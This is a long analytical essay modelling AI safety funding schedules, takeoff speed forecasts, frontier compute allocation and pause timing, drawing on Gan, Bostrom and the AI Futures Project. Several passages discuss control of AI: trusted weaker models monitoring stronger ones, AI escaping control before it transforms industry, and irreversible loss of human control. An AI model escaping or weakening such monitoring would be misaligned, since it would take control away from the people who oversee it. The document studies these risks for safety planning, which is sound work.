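As the window shrinks from two years to three months, her best early spending rises from about 4 percent of the fund a year to 15 percent. In the right-hand column, her savings go unused whenever she fails to notice that the window has opened. This halves the expected value of late research, which is the same as lowering *m* to 2.5.

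If the window is shorter, the schedule stays the same only if late work becomes productive enough to make up for the lost time. A window *k* times shorter requires *m* to rise by a factor of *k* to the power 1 − η. With η at 0.3, a window a quarter as long requires *m* to be about 2.6 times as high. A funder who would save 83 percent for a two-year window at *m* = 5 should save as much for a six-month window only if late work there is 13 times as productive as early work. For the same cut in the window, the factor is 3.5 if η is 0.1 and 1.7 if η is 0.6, because a lower η means returns diminish faster and better tools have more to make up for.

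Cheaper labour alone is unlikely to provide that much. If the cost of a research task halves every year for four years, a dollar buys 16 times as many tasks, but with η at 0.3 that yields only 2.3 times as much research. For cost alone to raise *m* to 5, the cost of a task would have to fall more than 200-fold, and it would have to fall a further 25-fold to offset a window a quarter as long. Most of the gain would have to come from AI with better judgment, or from researchers aiming their work better once they can study the systems that matter.

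Fast takeoffs and better AI help may well come together. In *AI Takeoff*, the LessWrong contributor ronbodkin (2026) adapted the AI Futures Project's model to separate two kinds of research judgment. One is predicting whether a small-scale result will hold at large scale, which AI can practise because the answer comes back quickly. The other is telling whether a good score reflects anything valuable, which is hard to measure. In the model's baseline, AI improves at the second kind a sixth as fast as at the first, and AI that dominates top experts arrives in February 2029. If AI improves at both equally fast, that date moves to June 2027.

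Much safety research depends on the second kind of judgment. In the fast version, the late window is short, but AI is better at the fuzzy tasks that people struggle to delegate. In the slow version, the window is long, but AI remains mediocre at those tasks. This is one blogger's model with assumed rates, and it gives no figure for safety research. But it is a reason to change *m* along with the window's length, whereas the table holds *m* fixed.

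### Why a short window may also be a worse one

Several things point the other way, because speed can damage late work as well as shorten it.

A fast takeoff gives fewer warnings and fewer test cases. Suppose it takes two months to find a fault in a new model, fix it and check the fix. A two-year takeoff leaves time for 12 such rounds, each building on the last, while a three-month takeoff leaves time for one. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast on METR's study of Anthropic, Rodriguez said that each model arrives sooner than the last, so there is less time to verify it before it helps to build the next. According to Forethought, the most workable ways of preventing an AI takeover use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones, help train them and harden critical systems against attack. A large jump in capability between one model and the next weakens all of these methods.

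Hiring takes longer than a fast takeoff would last. A newcomer who applied for a MATS fellowship on the day takeoff began would typically start her next position after the fellowship 13 to 19 months later. Forethought expects that if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, the safety community will be fairly rich from its investments but unable to spend most of the money effectively by then.

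AI workers could remove that obstacle. Forethought points out that once an AI can do a job, a funder can employ as many equally skilled copies as she can pay for, without having to search for them. That would make money spent late much more useful, but only if people control the AI and have a long time to use it, which is more likely in a slow takeoff. In a fast takeoff, the people hired beforehand would have to do most of the supervising.

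Money also buys less when researchers can't work in parallel. Cook and Corlouer expected that in the last months only a few highly skilled people, perhaps inside the leading company, would have the information and tools to do useful work, and that their research would be highly serial. In the two-window model, suppose that η keeps its usual value for late spending up to the early yearly rate, but falls to 0.1 above that rate. The best late spending rate is then 1.8 times the early rate instead of ten times, and the share to save for a six-month window drops from 55 to 18 percent.

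Early research can make those few people more effective. Cook and Corlouer assumed that doubling the stock of research beforehand raises these people's output in the final period by 23 percent. Adding this effect, with *m* still at 5 for the original split, lowers the six-month share from 55 to about 46 percent, because early money now helps in both windows.

Finally, a funder can't turn savings into results within weeks. If she could spend only a tenth of her remaining money in half a year, as Cook guessed, she would get half as much research from her savings (0.1 to the power 0.3 is 0.50). This has almost the same effect on her plans as recognising the window only half the time, so she should save 32 percent instead of 55. If both apply, she should save about 15 percent, close to the 11 percent she would save if she spent evenly and ignored takeoff. The 15 percent figure is too pessimistic,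 because Cook's guess already allowed for a funder's doubts about whether the alarm was real, but it shows that practical obstacles can remove most of the advantage of better tools.

She can reduce some of these obstacles in advance by choosing grantees early, keeping part of the fund in cash and agreeing on what would count as the start of the window. These steps make her savings more valuable.

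### Whether a very fast takeoff is worth preparing for

The model treats every unit of research as equally valuable, so it can't be used to assess one objection to early spending. If takeoff lasts only a few months, perhaps nothing a funder does beforehand will be enough. She should then assume a slower takeoff, since that is the only case in which her money matters, and save accordingly.

Whether the objection holds depends on the S-curve that Cook and Corlouer use for the chance of success. Suppose a takeoff is equally likely to leave a late window of three months or two years, again with *m* at 5 and four early years. One unit of research is what the whole fund would buy in a single early year. Near the middle of the curve, each extra unit adds about 25 percentage points to the chance of success. The funder can save 38 percent of the fund, the best share for the short window, or 83 percent,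 the best share for the long one.

| Research needed for an even chance of success | Share saved | Success with a 3-month window | Success with a 2-year window | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 units | 38% | 55% | 99% | 77% |
| 3.5 units | 83% | 46% | nearly 100% | 73% |
| 6 units | 38% | 9% | 92% | 50% |
| 6 units | 83% | 7% | 96% | 51% |
| 9 units | 38% | 0.5% | 35% | 18% |
| 9 units | 83% | 0.3% | 56% | 28% |

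When safety is hard, the argument from hopelessness is right, because a fast takeoff goes badly on either schedule and preparing for one lowers the overall chance of a good outcome by ten percentage points. When safety is easy, a slow takeoff goes well on either schedule, so the funder should prepare for a fast one. At intermediate difficulty, the choice of schedule hardly matters. The argument therefore holds only if even slow takeoffs are difficult enough to need most of the fund.

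Forethought expects takeover risk to be lower in slow takeoffs, which give governments and other funders time to respond, so extra money from the existing safety community adds less there. But nobody knows where on the curve a fast takeoff would fall. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz wrote that he had seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027. He also rejected any plan that depends on crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.

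Cook and Corlouer add that a funder should spend at a steadier rate if she will stay on the flat left-hand end of the curve whatever she does. A funder who considers fast takeoffs hopeless therefore has no reason to rush, but she gets little from her money in that case on any schedule.

The funder can also try to make takeoff slower. With the best split in each case, her fund produces 9.2 units of research if the late window lasts two years and 3.7 if it lasts three months. She would need 21 times as much money to get 9.2 units in the short window, so even a small chance of lengthening it could be worth more than a large increase in the research budget. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Cook and Corlouer doubted in 2022 that a funder could delay AGI much, particularly if it was close, and a pause needs the consent of companies and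 governments that no philanthropist controls. Their doubt may be too strong now that political interest in pacing has grown, but nobody has estimated what a month of delay costs.

### How views on takeoff speed developed

Most arguments about how quickly AI could improve itself date from before 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) traces the idea of rapid self-improvement to the statistician I. J. Good in the 1960s. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky defended a version known as "FOOM", in which one project's AI quickly outpaces the rest of the world. In his 2014 book on superintelligence, Nick Bostrom called the transition from human-level to superintelligent AI fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if months to years, and slow if decades to centuries. Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that progress would be continuous and that people would be able to see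 it coming.

Usage has since shifted towards the fast end of that scale. A two-year takeoff now counts as slow, but Bostrom would have called it moderate, and people who work on AI risk rarely discuss his slow takeoff any more. His fast takeoff would leave almost no late window. Even if late work were five times as productive, the best share to save for a one-week window would be under 5 percent.

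Tom Davidson later developed a framework, published by Open Philanthropy, that replaced some of these arguments with calculations. It started from the computing power needed to train AGI and divided AI research into many tasks that AI would automate one after another. Davidson estimated takeoff speed from the size of the gap between partial and full automation.

Views on what a fast takeoff means for work done beforehand have been less precise. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask which problems people can leave to aligned superintelligence and which will arise too early for that or have windows of opportunity that close too soon. For a budget, their question concerns the kind of work as much as the amount. A task whose window closes before good AI help arrives belongs in the early budget even if *m* is very high for everything else.

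Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that disagreement about AI risk is now largely about takeoff. Many people who worry little about extreme risks expect AGI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the real world. She proposes to measure takeoff by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, physical fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI can do all their intellectual work. Takeoff can be much longer by this measure than by one based on AI research. If AI could escape control before it changes industry, safety work has to be ready for the earlier takeoff, in AI research.

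### How long takeoff might last

The length of a takeoff depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If the factor by which AI speeds up the software side of AI research first doubles in six months, and each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, ten doublings take 19 months. If each later doubling instead takes 1.2 times as long, they take 13 years.

Those two ratios come from the AI Futures Project. The first is roughly what its *AI 2027* scenario assumed. The second is the median in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) when only the effect of AI's growing research judgment is counted. Doublings sped up in 38 percent of the simulations, and in 17 percent they sped up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*. The full model also includes growing computing power and better coding, so its takeoffs are faster than the 13-year figure suggests.

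| Source | Period measured | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder to superintelligence | 30% chance of under 1 year, 60% of under 3 years |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Automated Coder to AI that dominates top experts | 1.5 years at full speed |
| Davidson's toy model, November 2026 | Present to superintelligence | About a year, if software gains alone sustain the feedback |

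The model alone gave 26 and 43 percent for the odds in the first row. Lifland raised both, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses the 1.5 years as its full-speed baseline and allows 12 months of delay, about the time a rival would need to catch up, so a regulated takeoff could last at most 30 months.

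In August 2026 the AI Futures Project slightly slowed the takeoff in its forecasting model, because a company has to train a new AI model before it benefits from better software. Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, also set a minimum takeoff of six months in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for unknown sequential steps that the idealised model might leave out. Even without that minimum, most of the probability was on takeoffs longer than the three-month window in the tables above.

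The November evidence pushed several forecasters towards shorter takeoffs. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that if the acceleration METR found at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* describes years of progress compressed into months or less, because automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the mere thousands who now work on frontier AI.

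But the evidence is hard to check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data in METR's report, and Cotra herself said the debate urgently needs far more concrete evidence. Most people in the AI safety community still expect the extreme risks to be a few years away, not a few months.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the sceptics' case against the feedback loop. Ramez Naam argues that each gain in AI capability should speed up research by less than the one before, and that further acceleration would need exponentially more computing power and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of the process and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Both arguments favour a ratio above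 one for the doublings. Industry researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) mostly expected AI to take over programming first and whole research cycles later, but differed widely on how quickly an intelligence explosion would follow.

If the whole of takeoff were usable and late work were five times as productive, a 1.5-year takeoff would justify saving 79 percent of the fund. On Lifland's December odds, there is a 30 percent chance that the best share is below 71 percent and a 40 percent chance that it is above 88 percent. If a funder thinks she is equally likely to get three months or two years, and each unit of research is equally valuable, her best plan is to save 71 percent, the same as for a single one-year window. If instead each doubling of total research adds the same amount to the chance of success, as Cotton-Barratt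 assumed, the best share is about 62 percent, because research is then worth more in the case where there is less of it.

The late window and takeoff don't coincide, however. Agents already run experiments that have a score, before anyone has built an Automated Coder, so the window has probably opened for that work. It may also close before takeoff ends. Mowshowitz separates the arrival of superintelligence from the "point of no return", after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Research finished after that point is useless, even if AI is still improving.

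Takeoff speed is probably linked to the arrival date. Forethought expects early arrival to mean a fast takeoff, because software improvements feed back on themselves faster than improvements in chip design or chip production, and AI will probably automate software research first. Doublings sped up more sharply than in *AI 2027* in 17 percent of the AI Futures Project's 2025 simulations, and in 35 percent of those where AI matched the best human coders in 2027. Kokotajlo is less sure of the link, and partly thinks a late takeoff would be extremely fast because so much computing power would have accumulated by then.

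A funder who expects transformative AI to arrive early and take off fast may have only one early year instead of four. With a six-month late window and *m* at 5, she should spend 17 percent of her fund in that year, compared with 11 percent a year if she had four. If she has only a 50 percent chance of recognising the late window when it opens, she should spend 35 percent.

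## When to do safety research during takeoff

Once takeoff begins, AI systems do much of the safety research, so a company's chips become a main input to it. Computing power, or *compute*, is more like labour than money, since a company can't save this month's unused chip time for next month. Every month it has to divide its compute between serving customers, building stronger models (*capability research*) and making those models safer.

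Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled this division in two working papers of November 2026. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* is about who should give up compute for safety research, and when. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* is about whether a regulator can promise to limit both danger and delay. Neither paper has been peer reviewed. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the drafts, and reports checking all its output.

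The risk figures come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals for slowing American AI development. In that example a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. Both numbers are judgments by a small group of forecasters, and the percentages below depend on those judgments being right.

### How one company divides its chips

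The model has one company whose compute doubles every six months. At full speed it puts 50 percent into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into customers. Capability, *F*, runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at AI that dominates top experts. The danger at any moment is

$$\lambda = \left(h + j\,\frac{dF}{dt}\right)e^{-K}$$

Here λ is the monthly rate of catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. *h* is the danger from using a model of a given capability, which builds up each month. *j* is the danger from training a more capable model, which depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. Both grow with capability. *K* is safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves all later danger of both kinds. In a full-speed takeoff, three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the capability range, which the company crosses in the last three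 months.

When safety research gets its usual 5 percent of the company's compute, a month of it removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. Half of this progress comes from studying models already in use, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Doubling the share to 10 percent therefore speeds up progress by only a fifth, and using all compute for safety makes it 2.7 times as fast.

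The 8.3 percent is the least well-supported number in the model. The AI Futures Project guessed that strict regulation would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff would have the same effect and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to achieve this. If research is half as productive and the dangers are otherwise the same, the risk at full speed is 94 percent, and nearly tripling the safety share lowers it only to 88 percent. If research is one and a half times as productive, the same increase lowers the risk from 51 to 31 percent.

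### Why the best schedule starts high

Suppose a regulator lets the company move compute from customers to safety, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during takeoff, or about two months of average service. Capability research keeps its 50 percent of compute, so no model is delayed. With a constant schedule, the company can then devote up to 14.8 percent of its compute to safety.

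The best front-loaded schedule Gan found costs customers the same. It starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and lowers that share in steps, back to 5 percent about 15 months into takeoff. The table also gives results for lower starting risks because a 2022 forecast by the Samotsvety group put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent.

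| Schedule | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% | Full-speed risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant safety share | 57.7% | 16.3% | 6.3% |
| Front-loaded | 51.0% | 13.8% | 5.3% |

A schedule that changes only once, from 26 percent of compute to 5 percent after about 12 months, achieves most of the extra gain and gives 52.1 percent. With a 36-month takeoff and the same 75 percent starting risk, the front-loaded schedule lowers the risk to 25 percent, because the extra learning has twice as long to build up.

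Front-loading helps for two reasons. An extra unit of knowledge lowers all later danger by the same proportion, so it is worth more when more danger lies ahead. And a given share of compute is worth more to customers late in takeoff, when it means more chips running a better model. Gan assumes that the value of customers' services grows with the square root of their quantity and quality. The best split at any moment is the one where the last chip does equally much good in safety and with customers, which gives

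$$\frac{s}{c} \propto \left(\frac{\sigma A}{V}\right)^2$$

where *s* and *c* are the shares of compute for safety and customers, σ is the productivity of safety research, *A* is the danger still ahead, and *V* is what a given share of compute is worth to customers. In the baseline σ is constant. The table applies the formula to the dates and dangers of the full-speed path. It is a simplified calculation that ignores the 5 percent minimum for safety.

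| Month of takeoff | Danger still ahead | Value of a share to customers | Safety-to-customer ratio | Ratio if safety research also gains from extra chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 97% | 1.6 | 39 | 77 |
| 12 | 89% | 2.7 | 11 | 42 |
| 15 | 76% | 4.0 | 4 | 20 |
| 17 | 48% | 6.1 | 1 | 4 |

Only a ninth of the danger has passed by month 12, so the ratio falls steeply in the first year almost entirely because a share of compute becomes worth more to customers. If that value stayed constant, the ratio would still be 79 at month 12 and would fall to 23 by month 17. Safety work would still come early, but there would be much less reason to rush it into the first months.

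The baseline assumes that 5 percent of the company's compute produces as much safety knowledge at the end of takeoff as at the start, even though that share is eight times as many chips by the end. That assumption is hard to defend. The last column shows Gan's alternative case, in which the part of safety research that uses compute grows with the square root of the chips available. Growth in compute then helps customers and safety research equally, so it cancels out and the ratio falls more slowly.

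AI companies have not committed to a schedule like this. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, and did not suggest that the share should fall. It would be hard at present to check whether a company was following such a schedule. Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety, but it based the figure on best-effort labels for a single week.

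### Slowing capability research instead

The compute for safety could also come from capability research, which delays every later model. Knowledge then has more time to build up before each dangerous level, but the company also spends longer at each level. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, taking a point of compute from capability research removes 25 percent more danger than taking it from customers. It also delays the end of takeoff by about three days, so customers wait longer for the compute that capability research no longer needs. If customers could use more than about 64 percent of all compute once takeoff ends, they lose so much from the delay that taking compute from them is the better choice.

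With the 11.5 percent budget, this choice changes the risk by less than one percentage point. It matters more when the regulator is willing to sacrifice more. If customers can use all the freed compute, a budget three times as large makes it worth cutting capability research as well, which lowers the risk by a further 2 points. With a budget six times as large, that further reduction is 9 points. The cuts come at the very start of takeoff because slowing down then gives knowledge more time to accumulate before every later model, and adds months while the models are still fairly safe.

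The answer also depends on how much compute capability research uses. At the smaller budget, if capability research uses more than about 64 percent of compute, slowing it is cheaper however much compute customers can use. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. By that measure, Anthropic should slow capability research to do extra safety work, although the 73 percent also includes free users and internal use.

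Some safety research also makes models more capable, which makes it harder to fix a schedule in advance. Gan tested constant safety shares chosen before anyone knows how safety research works. When safety work had no effect on capability, these shares came within 0.3 percentage points of the best informed choice. When it sped up capability, the gap was nearly 6 points at the smaller budget, because an informed regulator would have used the time saved for more safety work.

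### What would make later work better

Safety research may become more productive during takeoff as AI systems take over more of it, which would raise σ in the formula. The best model at the end of takeoff is ten times as good for customers as the first, so under the square root its services are worth about 3.2 times as much. Safety research therefore has to become more than 3.2 times as productive before the best ratio of safety to customers can rise at any point.

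That condition is necessary but not sufficient, because *V* also grows with the number of chips and *A* shrinks as danger passes. If productivity rises smoothly with capability and the dangers follow the full-speed path, a rough calculation gives a required increase of about 16-fold. Even with that increase, the ratio would rise only briefly, around month 14. If safety research also gains from extra chips, the required increase is only about 3.4-fold at the start of takeoff and 5-fold by month 12.

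An increase of that size is plausible for problems that a computer can score, where AI agents already work far more cheaply than people, but there is much less evidence for it in open-ended research. The 3.2-fold threshold is a useful warning that postponing safety work within takeoff makes sense only if one expects much more than a modest improvement in tools, unless safety research benefits from extra chips about as much as customers do.

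If knowledge becomes less useful during takeoff, that also favours later work. In the baseline, what a company learns from its first models applies fully to its last. Gan also considers a case where this knowledge loses its effect in proportion to capability growth, with half gone by the end of takeoff. Unlike the yearly obsolescence rate δ, this loss depends on capability growth rather than time, which matches the worry that safety methods will stop working on much more capable models.

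### Where to put a one-year pause

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* applies the same considerations to a pause in capability research. A late pause benefits from better tools and more current knowledge, but it can't reduce the dangers that came before it, and the company has a more dangerous model during the pause.

The table gives the result for a 12-month pause, calculated from the scenario's inputs. Safety research stays at its usual share, and development then resumes at its original pace. The right-hand column assumes that productivity triples over takeoff, with the same total learning at full speed, and that half of the earliest knowledge is lost. Both columns start from a 75 percent risk without a pause.

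| Pause begins | Risk in the baseline | Risk if productivity triples and half of early knowledge is lost |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 40% | 59% |
| Month 6 | 43% | 57% |
| Month 9 | 46% | 57% |
| Month 12 | 52% | 58% |

In the baseline, the pause should begin at once. In the other case, the best start is around month 9, but waiting until then gains less than two percentage points over starting at once. Waiting until month 9 loses about 6 points if the baseline applies, so a regulator who doesn't know which case applies does better to start early.

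A limit on danger can also rule out late pauses. The regulator in this paper promises to keep the danger from each of three leading companies below about 1.6 percent a month, and to let no model arrive more than 12 months late. At full speed the company exceeds the danger limit in month 13, so a pause that starts later is too late to prevent that.

The final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without any safety research, so the company has to halve the danger almost six times. If it uses every chip for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of 17 of the 30 months before the deadline. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no schedule can meet both the safety limit and the deadline.

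Gan's own schedule, *learn-then-replay*, is an extreme form of front-loading. The company puts all its compute into safety for up to a year, then follows its original development path after that delay. Its compute quadruples in a year, so after a 12-month delay it can follow the path with an eighth of its chips instead of half and use the rest for safety or customers. This works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At 69 percent, with all the spare chips used for safety, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years' services. At the assumed productivity, the version with the smallest loss to customers needs only 7.5 months devoted entirely to safety, and customers lose 4.1 percent.

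### Bostrom's case for pausing late

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) recommends nearly the opposite, which is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work.

His argument starts from the fact that everyone alive will die without some great medical advance. He puts the average person's remaining life at 40 years and assumes that aligned superintelligence would extend it to about 1,400. On those numbers, launching it immediately increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. Waiting still makes sense if safety research lowers that chance quickly enough. In the simplest version the best wait is

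$$t^* = \frac{1}{z}\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+z)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

years, where *p*₀ is the risk of launching today, *z* is the yearly rate at which research lowers it, *m*₀ is the present yearly chance of dying (1 in 40) and *m*₁ is the chance after a successful launch (1 in 1,400).

If the risk is 20 percent and research lowers it by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If the risk is 50 percent and research makes the same progress, the best wait is more than nine years. If the risk is 75 percent and safety research is as productive as in Gan's scenario, the best wait is about 3.4 years, by which time the risk is down to 2 percent. So under the formula, rushing is not the best choice when the risk is high and research works. Gan's regulator could allow only one year because it faced a deadline, which stands for a rival's progress.

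The pause comes late in Bostrom's fuller model because he expects a "safety windfall" once AGI exists, when researchers can test the actual system instead of only its precursors and use it to help with the work. He assumes very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a return to the earlier pace as the easier problems run out. In his model, the best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years. If decision-makers can also speed up the arrival of AGI, this is often worthwhile because it brings the windfall forward.

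In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by another 20 percent. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Gan's schedules depend on capability rather than test results.

Much of the conflict with Gan comes from different assumptions about when AI becomes dangerous. In Bostrom's model, AI can cause a catastrophe only once people launch it, so the only harm from studying a finished system first is the ordinary deaths that happen meanwhile. In Gan's model, the company is in danger from the moment it trains an AI. At the end of a full-speed takeoff, just having the final AI in use creates a hazard rate of about 0.6 a month, so a one-month pause then would carry about a 44 percent chance of catastrophe. A late pause is therefore a good plan only if the company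 can contain the system while studying it.

Part of the conflict may also come from the meaning of AGI, which Bostrom deliberately leaves undefined. If it means something like the Automated Coder, his pause right after its arrival is the same as Gan's pause at the start of takeoff. If it means AI that already dominates top experts, Bostrom's pause would come after nearly all the danger has passed in Gan's model.

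Gan and Bostrom also disagree about the effect of compute growth during a pause. In Gan's view, the extra chips make a pause bearable for the company, because it can catch up with a smaller share of them. Bostrom lists the same growth among the risks of pausing, since AI could advance explosively once the pause ends. Gan's result therefore requires a regulator that can hold the company to its original pace afterwards. Bostrom also warns that pausing too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up its own lead by pausing, but in early 2026 he thought any such lead was only a few months.

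### Safety as a luxury

Economists who study growth and catastrophic risk have found a third pattern, in which societies spend a larger share of their income on safety as they get richer. Bostrom traces it to work by Robert Hall and Charles Jones on health spending, which Jones extended in *Life and Growth* (2016). As people get richer, they value extra consumption less, but another year of life keeps its value, so they give up more consumption for safety. In a 2020 paper, Leopold Aschenbrenner applied this to existential risk and suggested that humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build dangerous technology but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. If so, faster growth could increase the chance of long-term survival even if it raises the risk for a while.

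Whether growth gives people a reason to spend a larger share on safety depends on how they value consumption. If a year of life at consumption level *c* is worth 5 − 1/*c*, people with a consumption of 1 value an extra year of life at four years' consumption, and people ten times richer value it at 49 years' consumption. If a year is instead worth the square root of *c*, people value an extra year at two years' consumption however rich they are, so growth gives them no such reason. Gan's model of customers uses a square root.

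*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* names three assumptions that make its result run the other way.

| Question | Gan's assumption | Effect of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| How does growth change what customers' services are worth? | A unit of service has the same value at every date | If richer customers value extra services much less, growth makes safety relatively more valuable over time |
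| How long does the danger last? | It ends with takeoff | If it continues, late knowledge still has something to protect, which weakens front-loading |
| Do more chips make safety research faster? | No, only its share of compute matters | If they do, growth helps safety as well as customers |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) treat technology as a single thing that can advance faster or slower. They find that faster progress can lower total risk when standing still is also unsafe. A planner in their model cannot move effort from capability to safety, so the model is little help in deciding when a company should do its safety research.

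The growth models cover generations and Gan's covers 18 months, so both patterns could be right. A society might spend more on safety each decade and still do best to put most of its safety work into the first months of a takeoff. Continuing danger is also a weak objection to front-loading, because with constant research productivity it slows the shift away from safety but does not reverse it.

A more serious doubt concerns how customers value extra services, because that assumption drives most of the front-loading in the first year. Gan cites estimates by Demirer and colleagues that when the price of using a language model falls by 1 percent, customers buy only slightly more than 1 percent more. If prices reflect what the last unit is worth to customers, extra services lose value much faster than under a square root, and almost as fast as under a logarithm. With a logarithm, the growth of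 compute no longer favours early safety work. If customers also keep a constant share, the only remaining reason to do safety work early is that the danger ahead shrinks over time. This gives the milder schedule, in which the ratio is still 79 after a year. The estimates cover short-run behaviour, and customers may respond more strongly given time to find new uses.
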